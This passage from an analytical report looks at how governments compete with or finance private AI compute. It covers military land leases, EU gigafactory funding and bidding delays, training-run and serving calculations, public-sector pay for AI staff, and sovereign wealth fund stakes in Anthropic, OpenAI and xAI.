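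The military's standard terms are closer to an ordinary commercial lease. By law, leases of this kind normally last up to five years and the military can revoke them, which would make a data centre almost impossible to finance. The secretary of the service concerned can allow longer terms, and the Army is offering 25 years at the nine bases. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) sets out the other main conditions:

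- The developer pays at least a market rent, preferably in goods or services.
- It finds its own customers, because the Army does not promise to buy any electricity or compute.
- If the grid fails, it supplies the base with power within an hour and for at least 14 days.
- It is a US company with majority American ownership, a condition that SB Energy would probably fail.

The Air Force likewise expects data centres on its land to serve mainly commercial customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The Army sites at Fort Bliss and Dugway may differ. An Army spokesperson told Truthout (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*) that the leases there would run for 50 years, with payment in kind. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this payment includes a dedicated share of each data centre's computing power. The Army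 would then get compute without paying for a building, although it was still negotiating the terms when it announced the projects.

### Zones and hubs in Britain, France and China

Britain's AI Growth Zones give a place official status but do not transfer any land. At Culham in Oxfordshire, the first zone, the site belongs to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, which has looked for a private partner to build there. Elsewhere, developers mostly have to buy or lease land from its owners. OpenAI's British project would have used Cobalt Park and Blyth in north-east England (Kimani, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*), but it was paused even though the region had growth zone status.

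France did more to prepare sites in advance. In February 2025 its government published a list of 35 sites that it considered suitable for data centres, with early checks on land and grid access. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has also joined MGX, Mistral and Nvidia in a joint venture to plan a 1.4 GW campus near Paris, so the French state would own part of the project as well as help it find a site.

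China's planners approved eight national computing hubs in 2022, partly to move data processing from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper land and power. State-owned telecoms companies and private companies such as Tencent and Huawei have both built in these hubs, so they compete for plots there, although the policy also opens up land that neither might otherwise have used.

### How long permits take in Poland

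An average data centre project in Poland takes about 49 months, and the developer spends about 25 of those waiting for decisions, appeals and approvals. The developer has to deal with about 20 public authorities and other bodies. These figures, reported in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, come from the Polish data centre association, PLDCA, which represents developers, who want faster permits. The average probably also reflects ordinary data centres more than AI campuses, since Poland's data centres had a combined capacity of only 200 MW in 2025.

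The industry wants a special track that would limit the whole permit process for strategic projects to 12 months, and the government has promised a special law. If permits took 12 months instead of 25 and nothing else changed, a project would take 36 months, about a quarter less than now. The table shows the effect on a project that starts in January 2027.

| Case | Waiting for decisions | Other work | Opening |
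| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current average | 25 months | 24 months | February 2031 |
| Special track | 12 months | 24 months | January 2030 |
| All permits already in hand | None | 24 months | January 2029 |

Poland also wants one of the EU's gigafactories, which are supposed to start their first phase within 18 months of an award in early 2027. All three cases miss that deadline. A Polish bid would therefore need an existing building or a site where construction had already begun. A special law passed now would help later projects more than this bid.

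The number of authorities may matter as much as their speed. Suppose each of the 20 bodies has a 95% chance of answering on time, independently of the others, and the project has to wait for the slowest. The chance that all 20 are on time is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With five bodies it would be 77%, so merging approvals could save more time than shortening each deadline. But the 25 months also include appeals, and a law that shortened those would reduce the neighbours' power to object.

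### Local opposition and national priority

About three in five American adults oppose new data centres in their area, according to an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey (reported in Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Opposition had risen sharply in about four months and was strongest among people under 30. Soha's Vietnamese-language article *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu* reports that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's best-known concentration of data centres, has stopped accepting new applications for a year.

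Opponents have changed projects as well as blocked them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that uses far less water.

In 2025 Angela Rayner, then Britain's housing secretary, overruled the local council and approved a data centre near Iver in Buckinghamshire. Campaigners went to court, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the permission should not stand because of mistakes over the project's environmental effects. The intervention was meant to save time but ended up delaying the project.

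Federal land gives American developers stronger protection against local opposition. At some of the nine Army bases, the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction, which may limit what state and local authorities can regulate. According to the National Law Review, this could make the bases more attractive now that opposition is widespread. In 2025, developers hesitated to accept the military's security rules and leasing restrictions because they could still find comparable private sites.

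This protection has gaps. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement for Paducah, even though the federal government owns the land. The Army also requires bidders to assess likely opposition and explain how they would respond. In a RAND exercise, 14 participants from government and industry worked through an invented scenario in which protests, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes at a federally approved site grew into a security crisis. The exercise is weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but it suggests officials take the risk seriously.

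The Department of Energy's decision to turn down the proposals for Oak Ridge is harder to interpret. The only reason it gave was that it wanted to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah. Local opposition may have played a part, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The two surrounding counties have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centres, but these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

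### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Being near a military base has become a danger in the Gulf, although American developers may see a base as a safe place to build. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third facility in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

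AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centres. A customer that keeps copies of its data in two zones can survive a fire or power cut in one, but this does not help if an attacker hits several zones. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain and the whole region went offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones.

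AWS began advising customers to leave Bahrain after the March damage, and most did so before the April failure, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The lasting harm was therefore mostly to the region's computing capacity and to confidence in the region. AWS has promised only another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

A state-owned data centre with no second site abroad would have fared worse. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that a hyperscaler can move work to another country much more easily than a government that runs its own infrastructure. One solution is a "digital embassy", where a state keeps servers abroad under its own law. Estonia has stored copies of core government databases this way in Luxembourg since 2019, but no Gulf state has such an arrangement yet. A small country within range of an enemy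 may make its data less secure by keeping all of it at home in the name of sovereignty.

The strikes also changed the UAE's plans for its 5 GW campus, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a possible target in a video. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plans. The first gigawatt would probably go ahead at the original site with extra protection, while the rest would be spread across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

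Spreading the campus out would make training less efficient, because training works best with the chips close together, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran : la menace des bombardements bouleverse la stratégie* notes. The size of the effect depends on how small the sites are. If the UAE built five sites of 1 GW each, every site could still hold about 300,000 Vera Rubin chips. Only the very largest training runs would need more than one site, and running finished models would hardly be affected.

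Protection against ordinary intruders looks affordable. Consultants cited by EnterpriseAM say advanced security can add up to 5% to construction costs. Brookfield expects to spend about 30% of its Paducah budget on construction and the rest on equipment. If the same split applied to Stargate UAE's $30 billion first phase, advanced security would add up to $450 million, or 1.5% of the total. Missile interceptors and underground halls would cost more.

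Tenants may be harder to secure. In September Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it had been expected to take. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress. Even so, the Middle East has 2.2 GW of data centre capacity under construction, on top of the roughly 1 GW it already has.

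### Landlords more than rivals

States generally act more as landlords than as rivals for sites. American agencies offered their best-connected land to companies instead of keeping it for public compute. Public laboratories such as Argonne mostly put new supercomputers on land they already have. Even in the UAE, where the national security adviser controls G42, American companies are expected to use much of the campus. Competition is most direct in China, because state telecoms companies build in the same hubs as private companies.

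As landlords, governments still decide who gets the best sites, but the American leases last for decades. If a later US government wanted to build a large public AI campus, it might find private tenants on the most suitable federal land. Taking part of the rent in compute, as the Army reportedly plans to do, would reduce that problem. A 5% share of a 1 GW campus would be 50 MW, enough for about 15,000 chips at the power per chip implied by Humain's Vera Rubin order. Those chips would be obsolete long before a 50-year lease ended, so the contract would have to guarantee a share of the site's capacity and specify who pays for replacement chips.

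## Can state programmes match private builders in scale and staff?

State programmes can't currently match the largest private builders. A government can afford a machine big enough to train a strong model, but it would struggle to pay for the experiments needed before training, or to serve the model to hundreds of millions of people afterwards. Staffing is a separate problem that depends more on pay rules than on the size of the budget.

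### Who owns the world's AI compute

The five largest hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates these shares from chipmakers' sales, divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts the counts to H100-equivalents. Google held about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents.

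The method is limited because it counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which can be months before the chip runs, and because it relies on the part of the analysts' research that they publish. The 71% is therefore a good guide to who has bought the chips, but a rougher guide to who could use them that month.

Ownership figures for 2026 are not yet available, but deliveries suggest the concentration has continued. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those chips amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of all the AI compute chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Some may belong to Anthropic, which planned to buy TPUs of its own this year.

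How much governments own is harder to establish. Sovereign projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 machines that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they opened. Companies' share of the listed performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% by March 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed owners.

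The 15% public share is probably too high, because the list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and governments publicise their machines more than companies do. If the list contained every public machine, the true share would be 15% of that 10% to 20%, or between 1.5% and 3%. The real figure is presumably between 1.5% and 15%, and I expect it to be nearer the bottom of that range.

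The gap has also been widening. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019, compared with 1.9-fold for leading public machines. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one, xAI's Colossus. At those growth rates, that share would fall to about 11% by March 2027.

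### What the EU is offering for its gigafactories

The EU's gigafactory call is the most ambitious attempt to close this gap with public money. It has two lots, one for smaller sites and one for larger ones, and each site grows in two phases. The call measures site size against the most powerful of Europe's 19 "AI Factories", the smaller public centres the EU already supports. The table combines the terms in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) with the latest deadlines.

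| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Chips in phase one, compared with the top AI Factory | At least as many | Up to twice as many |
| Chips in phase two | At least 3 times as many | At least 4 times as many |
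| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

Member states have to match the EU's money. Seven sites at the maximum would receive €5 billion from the EU and €5 billion from national budgets, making up the headline €10 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU's half, for phase one, is available now. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians have not agreed, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

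National governments have pledged about €3 billion, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites Politico. Germany pledged €1 billion of that. Eighteen of the 27 EU member states have pledged money, with Lithuania pledging the least, at €1 million. The Dutch government wrote in March that it had no room in its budget. Five countries have each set aside money for a larger site, but there are only three such sites, so some of the pledged money will probably never be spent.

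EuroHPC and the 18 states are anchor customers for computing time, so private investors have to pay for construction first. The public payments start only once a site is running, which for many governments means 2028, and are spread over the following five years.

Officials have capped public funding at 35% of the total investment, so a larger site that received the full €2 billion from the EU and its host would need a total investment of at least €5.7 billion. Phase one provides only €400 million for such a site, or 7% of that total. A bank would see that the project's anchor customer has firmly committed to a small part of the cost and hopes to commit to more.

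The real public share may be lower still. Fakti.bg reports that the public money covers only the AI chips, and that the consortium pays for buildings, network connections, software, staff and electricity. A 2025 EuroHPC JU draft likewise proposed grants of up to 35% of the capital cost of "the compute infrastructure". If chips and other equipment make up 70% of a site's cost, as Brookfield expects at Paducah, the maximum grant would cover about a quarter of the total.

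### Why bidders have hesitated

More than 70 groups expressed interest when the EU asked informally in 2025. The formal call has gone less well. Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November 2026, nobody had bid, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This is weak evidence by itself, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The organisers then moved the deadline to 3 December, and later changed it again for both lots.

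Bidders for the smaller sites got until February because some governments had not finished approving their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho reports that the deadline for the larger sites was extended because bidders needed more time to prepare. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to bid, told Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that yet another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

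Participants also doubt that enough customers want to train their own models. Fakti.bg reports that the rules reserve half of each site's capacity for training models and half for running them, while industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. On those figures, a site that filled the running half would have customers for only about 43% of the training half. An operator allowed to move chips between the two could avoid leaving that capacity idle.

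There is some demand. Lupa.cz reports that Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise together want tens of megawatts from the Czech site. But Multiverse is also a member of the Spanish consortium, so the same customer may appear in two bids. OpenAI would be a much larger tenant, and it said in 2025 that it had offered to join consortia (Orru, 2025, *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*). The rules allowed this as long as European companies held the majority. A site that relied on OpenAI might be full, but it would do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American developers.

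### Whether the EU's budget buys enough chips

The most powerful AI Factory is built around JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. A gigafactory with three times as many would have 72,000 chips, and one with four times as many would have 96,000, so the usual figure of 100,000 chips per gigafactory fits only the larger sites. All seven gigafactories together would need about 576,000 chips by the end of phase two.

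Whether €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) is enough depends on which chips the consortia buy. At Nvidia's rate of $18 billion per gigawatt for Hopper equipment, and 1.5 kW per chip, 576,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. The same number of Vera Rubin chips, at $40 billion per gigawatt and 3.3 kW per chip, would cost $76 billion, more than twice the budget. Consortia will probably have to buy cheaper chips or persuade the EU to count performance instead of processors.

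The original plan offered more money per site. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories, or €4 billion each. It is now offering €10 billion for up to seven, or about €1.4 billion each, and chips have since become more expensive.

The first sites are supposed to open by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). If all 576,000 chips were running by then and each was worth 2.5 H100-equivalents, like the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, they would total 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is about nine weeks of Broadcom's TPU shipments at that quarter's rate, and 7% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the world's compute doubles every year until the end of 2028, which is slower than it has been growing, the seven sites would have less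 than 1% of it. With chips four times as powerful, they would have between 3% and 4%.

### British, Indian and American programmes beside private spending

Britain's £1.1 billion plan is much smaller. It includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, of which £400 million is for chips, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Eastern Eye reports that the rest goes to a £120 million programme for new chip technology, up to £150 million for an investment fund and £80 million for skills. The supercomputer is due by 2030. If the government spent all £400 million on Vera Rubin systems at the price implied by Nvidia's figures, it would get about 4,000 chips. It plans to spend £150 million of that on novel chips, so it will get fewer from Nvidia.

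An earlier UK government policy paper offered up to £2 billion for public compute, including over £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource, the country's pool of public AI machines, 20 times larger by 2030. This may overlap with the new plan, so adding the two together could count some money twice.

India gets more chips for its money by subsidising their use instead of buying them. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. It set aside about 44% of this for compute, and uses that money to cover up to 40% of what private cloud providers charge approved users. The compute budget comes to about $15,000 for each of the mission's 34,381 GPUs, well below the $26,000 price of an H100, and the providers bear the risk that their chips go out of date. But 14 separate providers own the chips, so no single user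 can train on all of them at once.

The United States has the largest public machines. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion. Solstice, the biggest system Nvidia announced for Argonne in 2025, is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, about as many as a larger gigafactory. The Department of Energy is sharing the cost with companies, which also get to use the machine. Even the country with the most experience of public supercomputers seems to need private money to build at this scale.

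| Programme or buyer | Spending | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private hoped for | Mostly from 2028 |
| British AI Hardware Plan | £1.1 billion | To 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion | Five years from 2024 |
| El Capitan | About $600 million | One machine |
| OpenAI, compute only | About $50 billion | 2026 |
| All AI data centres and chips worldwide | Nearly $1 trillion | 2026, annual rate |

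The last two figures come from Epoch AI. Hyperscalers account for most of the trillion, and at that rate the industry spends as much as the whole gigafactory budget, public and private, in about 13 days. OpenAI alone will spend more on compute this year than Europe hopes to invest in all seven sites.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public programmes, because much private compute isn't used for frontier AI. Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google rents out about half of its compute. A government that wants to support climate research or train a national language model isn't competing with those uses.

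### How large a machine a training run needs

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40% of their peak rate, as Pilz and colleagues also assume, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and needs 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

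The same calculation gives a time for other machines. The table treats every chip as an H100, although India's pool contains a mix of chips.

| Machine | Chips | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 531 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 121 |
| IndiaAI pool, if it were one machine | 34,381 | 84 |
| Smaller gigafactory, phase two | 72,000 | 40 |
| Cluster of 100,000 | 100,000 | 29 |
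| Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.7 |

A run of this size is large even by the standards of frontier developers. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan disclosed the models' compute use in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which responded to a proposal that developers limit the pace of AI with shared measures.

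This is the best evidence that state programmes are not hopelessly small. On these assumptions, JUPITER, which already exists, could train a model of that size in four months if it did no other work. A smaller gigafactory could do it in six weeks.

Many governments could also afford the price. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost some $210 million at an illustrative rent of $3 an hour. Smaller runs cost much less. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had told him that training Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

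### Why developers use far more than that

OpenAI is spending $50 billion a year, far more than one training run costs, largely because the final run is a small part of the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its compute for the year roughly equally between research and serving users. The research half could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations every three or four days. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments, according to earlier work by Epoch AI.

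Researchers need these experiments because they can't tell in advance which changes to a model will help. They try many at small scale, discard most and repeat the promising ones at larger scale. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute must either test fewer ideas or test them on smaller models, where the results are less reliable. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, not counting experiments.

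Training has also changed so that a single large run is less useful. Developers first train a model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. In a comparison by Kaplan, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. The difference came from the training after the first stage. A public laboratory that copied only the large first run would miss much of what makes current models good.

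Serving users can take even more compute, because the amount needed grows with the number of users and with what they ask for. If a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and a chip achieves 10¹⁴ operations a second while serving it, the chip produces 500 tokens a second.

| Users | Tokens per user per day | Chips needed on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 civil servants | 20,000 | 230 |
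| 500,000 civil servants, with AI agents | 1 million | 11,600 |
| 10 million citizens | 20,000 | 4,600 |
| 10 million citizens, with AI agents | 1 million | 231,000 |

The agents make the biggest difference, because an agent working on a task for hours uses far more tokens than a person asking a few questions. These figures are averages, and a real service would need extra chips for busy hours.

A government can run an assistant for its own staff on a few hundred chips, and existing public machines are large enough for that. Offering every citizen an AI agent would take more than two of the larger gigafactories for a population of 10 million. The case for state compute looks strongest for smaller projects, where private companies have little advantage in scale.

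Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars. Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and in its judgement three of them have not got their money's worth. It attributes Meta's poor results to dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership. Meta got those results with a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a government shouldn't expect chips alone to produce a frontier model.

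### How full public machines are

Demand for public machines usually exceeds the time available. In three months, British start-ups requested 67 million GPU-hours from the Sovereign AI Fund. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine that opened in 2025, could supply about 48 million hours in a year if every chip ran without a break. The requests exceeded that by 40%, and researchers want to use the same machines. A single run of 10²⁶ operations needs 69 million hours, so one frontier-sized project would use about as much time as all of the 200-odd applicants requested.

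American laboratories have been oversubscribed for longer. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme, which gives scientists time on its largest computers, has often received requests for two or three times the hours it can award. Like the British requests, these are probably inflated because the time is free. The number of applicants willing to pay even a small part of the cost would be a better measure of demand, and the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised prices come closer to testing that than free allocation does.

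Chips can sit idle even on an oversubscribed machine. Operators of large research machines commonly report that jobs occupy 80% to 90% of capacity. Some of the idle time is deliberate, because to start a job that needs 4,000 chips on a machine with 5,000, the operator has to let smaller jobs finish and leave their chips empty until enough are free. Even an occupied chip may do less than half the arithmetic it is capable of, which is why the training calculation uses 40%.

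It is hard for one machine to serve both model developers and universities, because a developer wants the whole machine for months while a university wants to run hundreds of small projects side by side. If Isambard-AI spent 531 days on one large model, everyone else would have to go elsewhere. The gigafactories could avoid this conflict because they are larger, but their stated users include start-ups, universities and public authorities, and the operators will have to decide how much computing capacity any one user can have.

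### Pay, visas and the competition for staff

A large public programme needs engineers to run the data centre and, if it wants its own models, researchers to train them. Both can usually earn more at a private company, but the difference is far greater for researchers.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000 (roughly $200,000) a year. That is generous for the British civil service, but Anthropic was then advertising base salaries of more than $300,000 for many research engineers, plus shares. The New York Times reported that Meta, trying to catch up with its rivals, offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. That offer was exceptional, and a public body can hire good people without matching it, but it shows how little some companies worry about the cost of staff.

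Specialist staff cost far less than compute. Employing 200 specialists at €400,000 each would cost a gigafactory €80 million a year, less than 2% of the €4.3 billion that an average site is expected to cost. Most governments could afford that. They are more often held back by pay scales that don't allow a junior researcher to earn more than a minister.

The programmes in this report differ a lot in how freely they can set pay. Universities run Isambard-AI and Dawn and mostly pay university salaries. The EU's gigafactories will belong to industry-led consortia, which can pay what they like, though the EU's contribution apparently won't cover staff. State-owned companies such as Humain are also free of civil service rules. A government that wants to hire from frontier developers therefore has a practical reason to work through a company, even if it would prefer to own the machine directly.

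Training new people takes longer but costs less. Britain's plan allots £80 million, about 7% of its total, to AI hardware skills. Suppliers are also building teams in Europe. Lupa.cz reports that DataSentics, a originally Czech firm that has since changed owners, is building a division of about 1,000 people inside the French computer maker Bull and developing open-source software to run on the hardware. A national programme that buys from Bull would benefit from those engineers' work without having to recruit them.

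US visa rules have given other countries a chance to compete for staff. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers abroad, initially for a year. Frontier AI developers can easily afford the fee, so it probably mattered more to universities and start-ups.

European governments had already begun to recruit researchers from the United States. The European Commission set aside €500 million for "Choose Europe" from 2025 to 2027, across all fields of science. Britain's £54 million Global Talent Fund aimed to bring in 60 to 80 researchers over five years. That comes to between £675,000 and £900,000 a person, which is less competitive than it sounds because it also covers their research costs and is spread over several years.

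Gulf states can offer more, including no personal income tax and, in the UAE, residence visas of up to ten years. They also recruit where researchers already live. In 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley to develop large models. An overseas laboratory looks even more sensible since the Iranian attacks of 2026, which have presumably made some candidates less willing to move to the region.

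People move in both directions between governments and frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and Jade Leung left OpenAI for senior posts at Britain's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined its American counterpart in 2024, and that institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, moved to Anthropic the following year. These few well-known cases all involve bodies that test models, and they don't show how many people move overall. They suggest that a public body can attract experienced researchers when it offers work they can't do elsewhere, such as testing several companies' models before release. A public data centre that tries to copy OpenAI's work has less to offer them.

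## Do sovereign wealth funds compete with AI companies or finance them?

Sovereign wealth funds mostly finance AI companies. A fund competes with them only where its state also runs data centres and sells computing capacity, as Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia do. A state that can't hire enough researchers or get enough chips to train a frontier model can still buy a stake in a company that trains one. State investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore all bought such stakes in 2026.

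### Why a rich state buys in

G42, the Emirati AI company, wanted 100,000 advanced chips a year, but by July 2026 it had received only a first batch of the 35,000 that Washington had approved, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The article also cites an estimate that about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

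The war with Iran has made building at home less profitable too. Before the war, developers in the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100 MW data centre, slightly less time than in the United States. Just Security assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. On those fairly cautious assumptions, a UAE data centre would probably earn less than an American one.

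Buying shares also spreads the risk. A state that funds a national laboratory relies on one team, while Abu Dhabi's MGX owns stakes in three competing developers.

### The main holdings

The table lists the largest deals of 2026 in which state investors took part. The figures come mainly from announcements by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI (2026), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund QIA (2026), Humain (2026) and the Australian asset manager Macquarie (2026). The xAI total comes from NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* (2026), and the Aligned figure comes from the buyers' statement, *AIP, MGX and BlackRock’s GIP close acquisition of Aligned Data Centers*. GIC and Temasek are Singapore's two state investors.

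| Date | Deal | State investors | Size of the whole deal | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | xAI funding round | MGX, Humain | $20 billion | NDTV, Humain |
| February | Anthropic, Series G | GIC (joint lead), MGX (co-lead), QIA, Temasek | $30 billion | Anthropic |
| March | OpenAI funding round | MGX (co-lead), Temasek | $122 billion | OpenAI |
| May | Anthropic, Series H | GIC (co-lead), MGX, QIA, Temasek | $65 billion | Anthropic, QIA |
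| 2026 | Purchase of Aligned Data Centers | MGX, with Kuwaiti and Singaporean money | About $40 billion | AIP, MGX and GIP |
| August | Theseus, new data centres for Anthropic | GIC (part-owner) | Not disclosed | Macquarie |

The size of a funding round is a poor indicator of how much any one fund paid. Bloomberg puts GIC's total investment in Anthropic at more than $4.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. GIC helped lead both of Anthropic's 2026 rounds, which raised $95 billion in total, but even if it had spent the whole $4.5 billion on them, it would have supplied only about 5% of the money. Humain put $3 billion into xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed in February. Humain's shares became about 0.24% of the combined company, according to a Bloomberg estimate in EnterpriseAM.

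The Qatar Investment Authority has joined three Anthropic funding rounds in a row since September 2025 without publishing its share of any of them. It has also invested in xAI and committed about $1 billion to a data centre venture with the American investment firm Blue Owl, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025).

MGX invests money for outside investors as well as for Abu Dhabi. In this respect it works more like a private investment manager with a state sponsor than a traditional sovereign wealth fund. NDTV reports that its first fund raised $49 billion from investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, and that MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year.

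Anthropic refused money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). When the company filed to list its shares on 26 October 2026, it named no Gulf investor with a stake of 5% or more, the threshold for disclosure, according to EnterpriseAM.

MGX's later figures are consistent with this. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the 19 November closing price of $97.17. Amazon's 1.92 billion Anthropic shares were 14.7% of the company, which implies about 13.1 billion shares in total, worth $1.27 trillion at that price. MGX's gain was therefore equal to 1.6% of the company's value. If MGX owned 5%, it would have paid about $43 billion for its shares, nearly as much as its whole first fund.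 Other vehicles linked to Abu Dhabi also hold shares, so the emirate's combined stake is probably larger than MGX's.

### What a stake brings

An investor might want profit, a seat on the board, reserved computing capacity, a data centre in its own country or influence over policy. In the table, a dash means neither side has announced such a benefit.

| Holding | Profit | Board or ownership rights | Compute reserved for the investor | Data centre at home | Influence over policy |
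| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX in Anthropic | $20 billion on paper | – | – | – | Suggested by EnterpriseAM |
| MGX in OpenAI | Not disclosed | – | – | Stargate UAE, under a separate agreement | Suggested by EnterpriseAM |
| MGX in xAI, now SpaceX | Not disclosed | – | – | – | Suggested by EnterpriseAM |
| QIA in Anthropic | Not disclosed | – | – | – | – |
| Humain in xAI, now SpaceX | Not disclosed | – | – | More than 500 MW planned | – |
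| GIC and Temasek in Anthropic | Not disclosed | – | – | – | – |
| Temasek in OpenAI | Not disclosed | – | – | – | – |
| GIC in Theseus | Rent from Anthropic | Part-owner | – | – | – |
| MGX and partners in Aligned | Not disclosed | Full owners | – | – | – |

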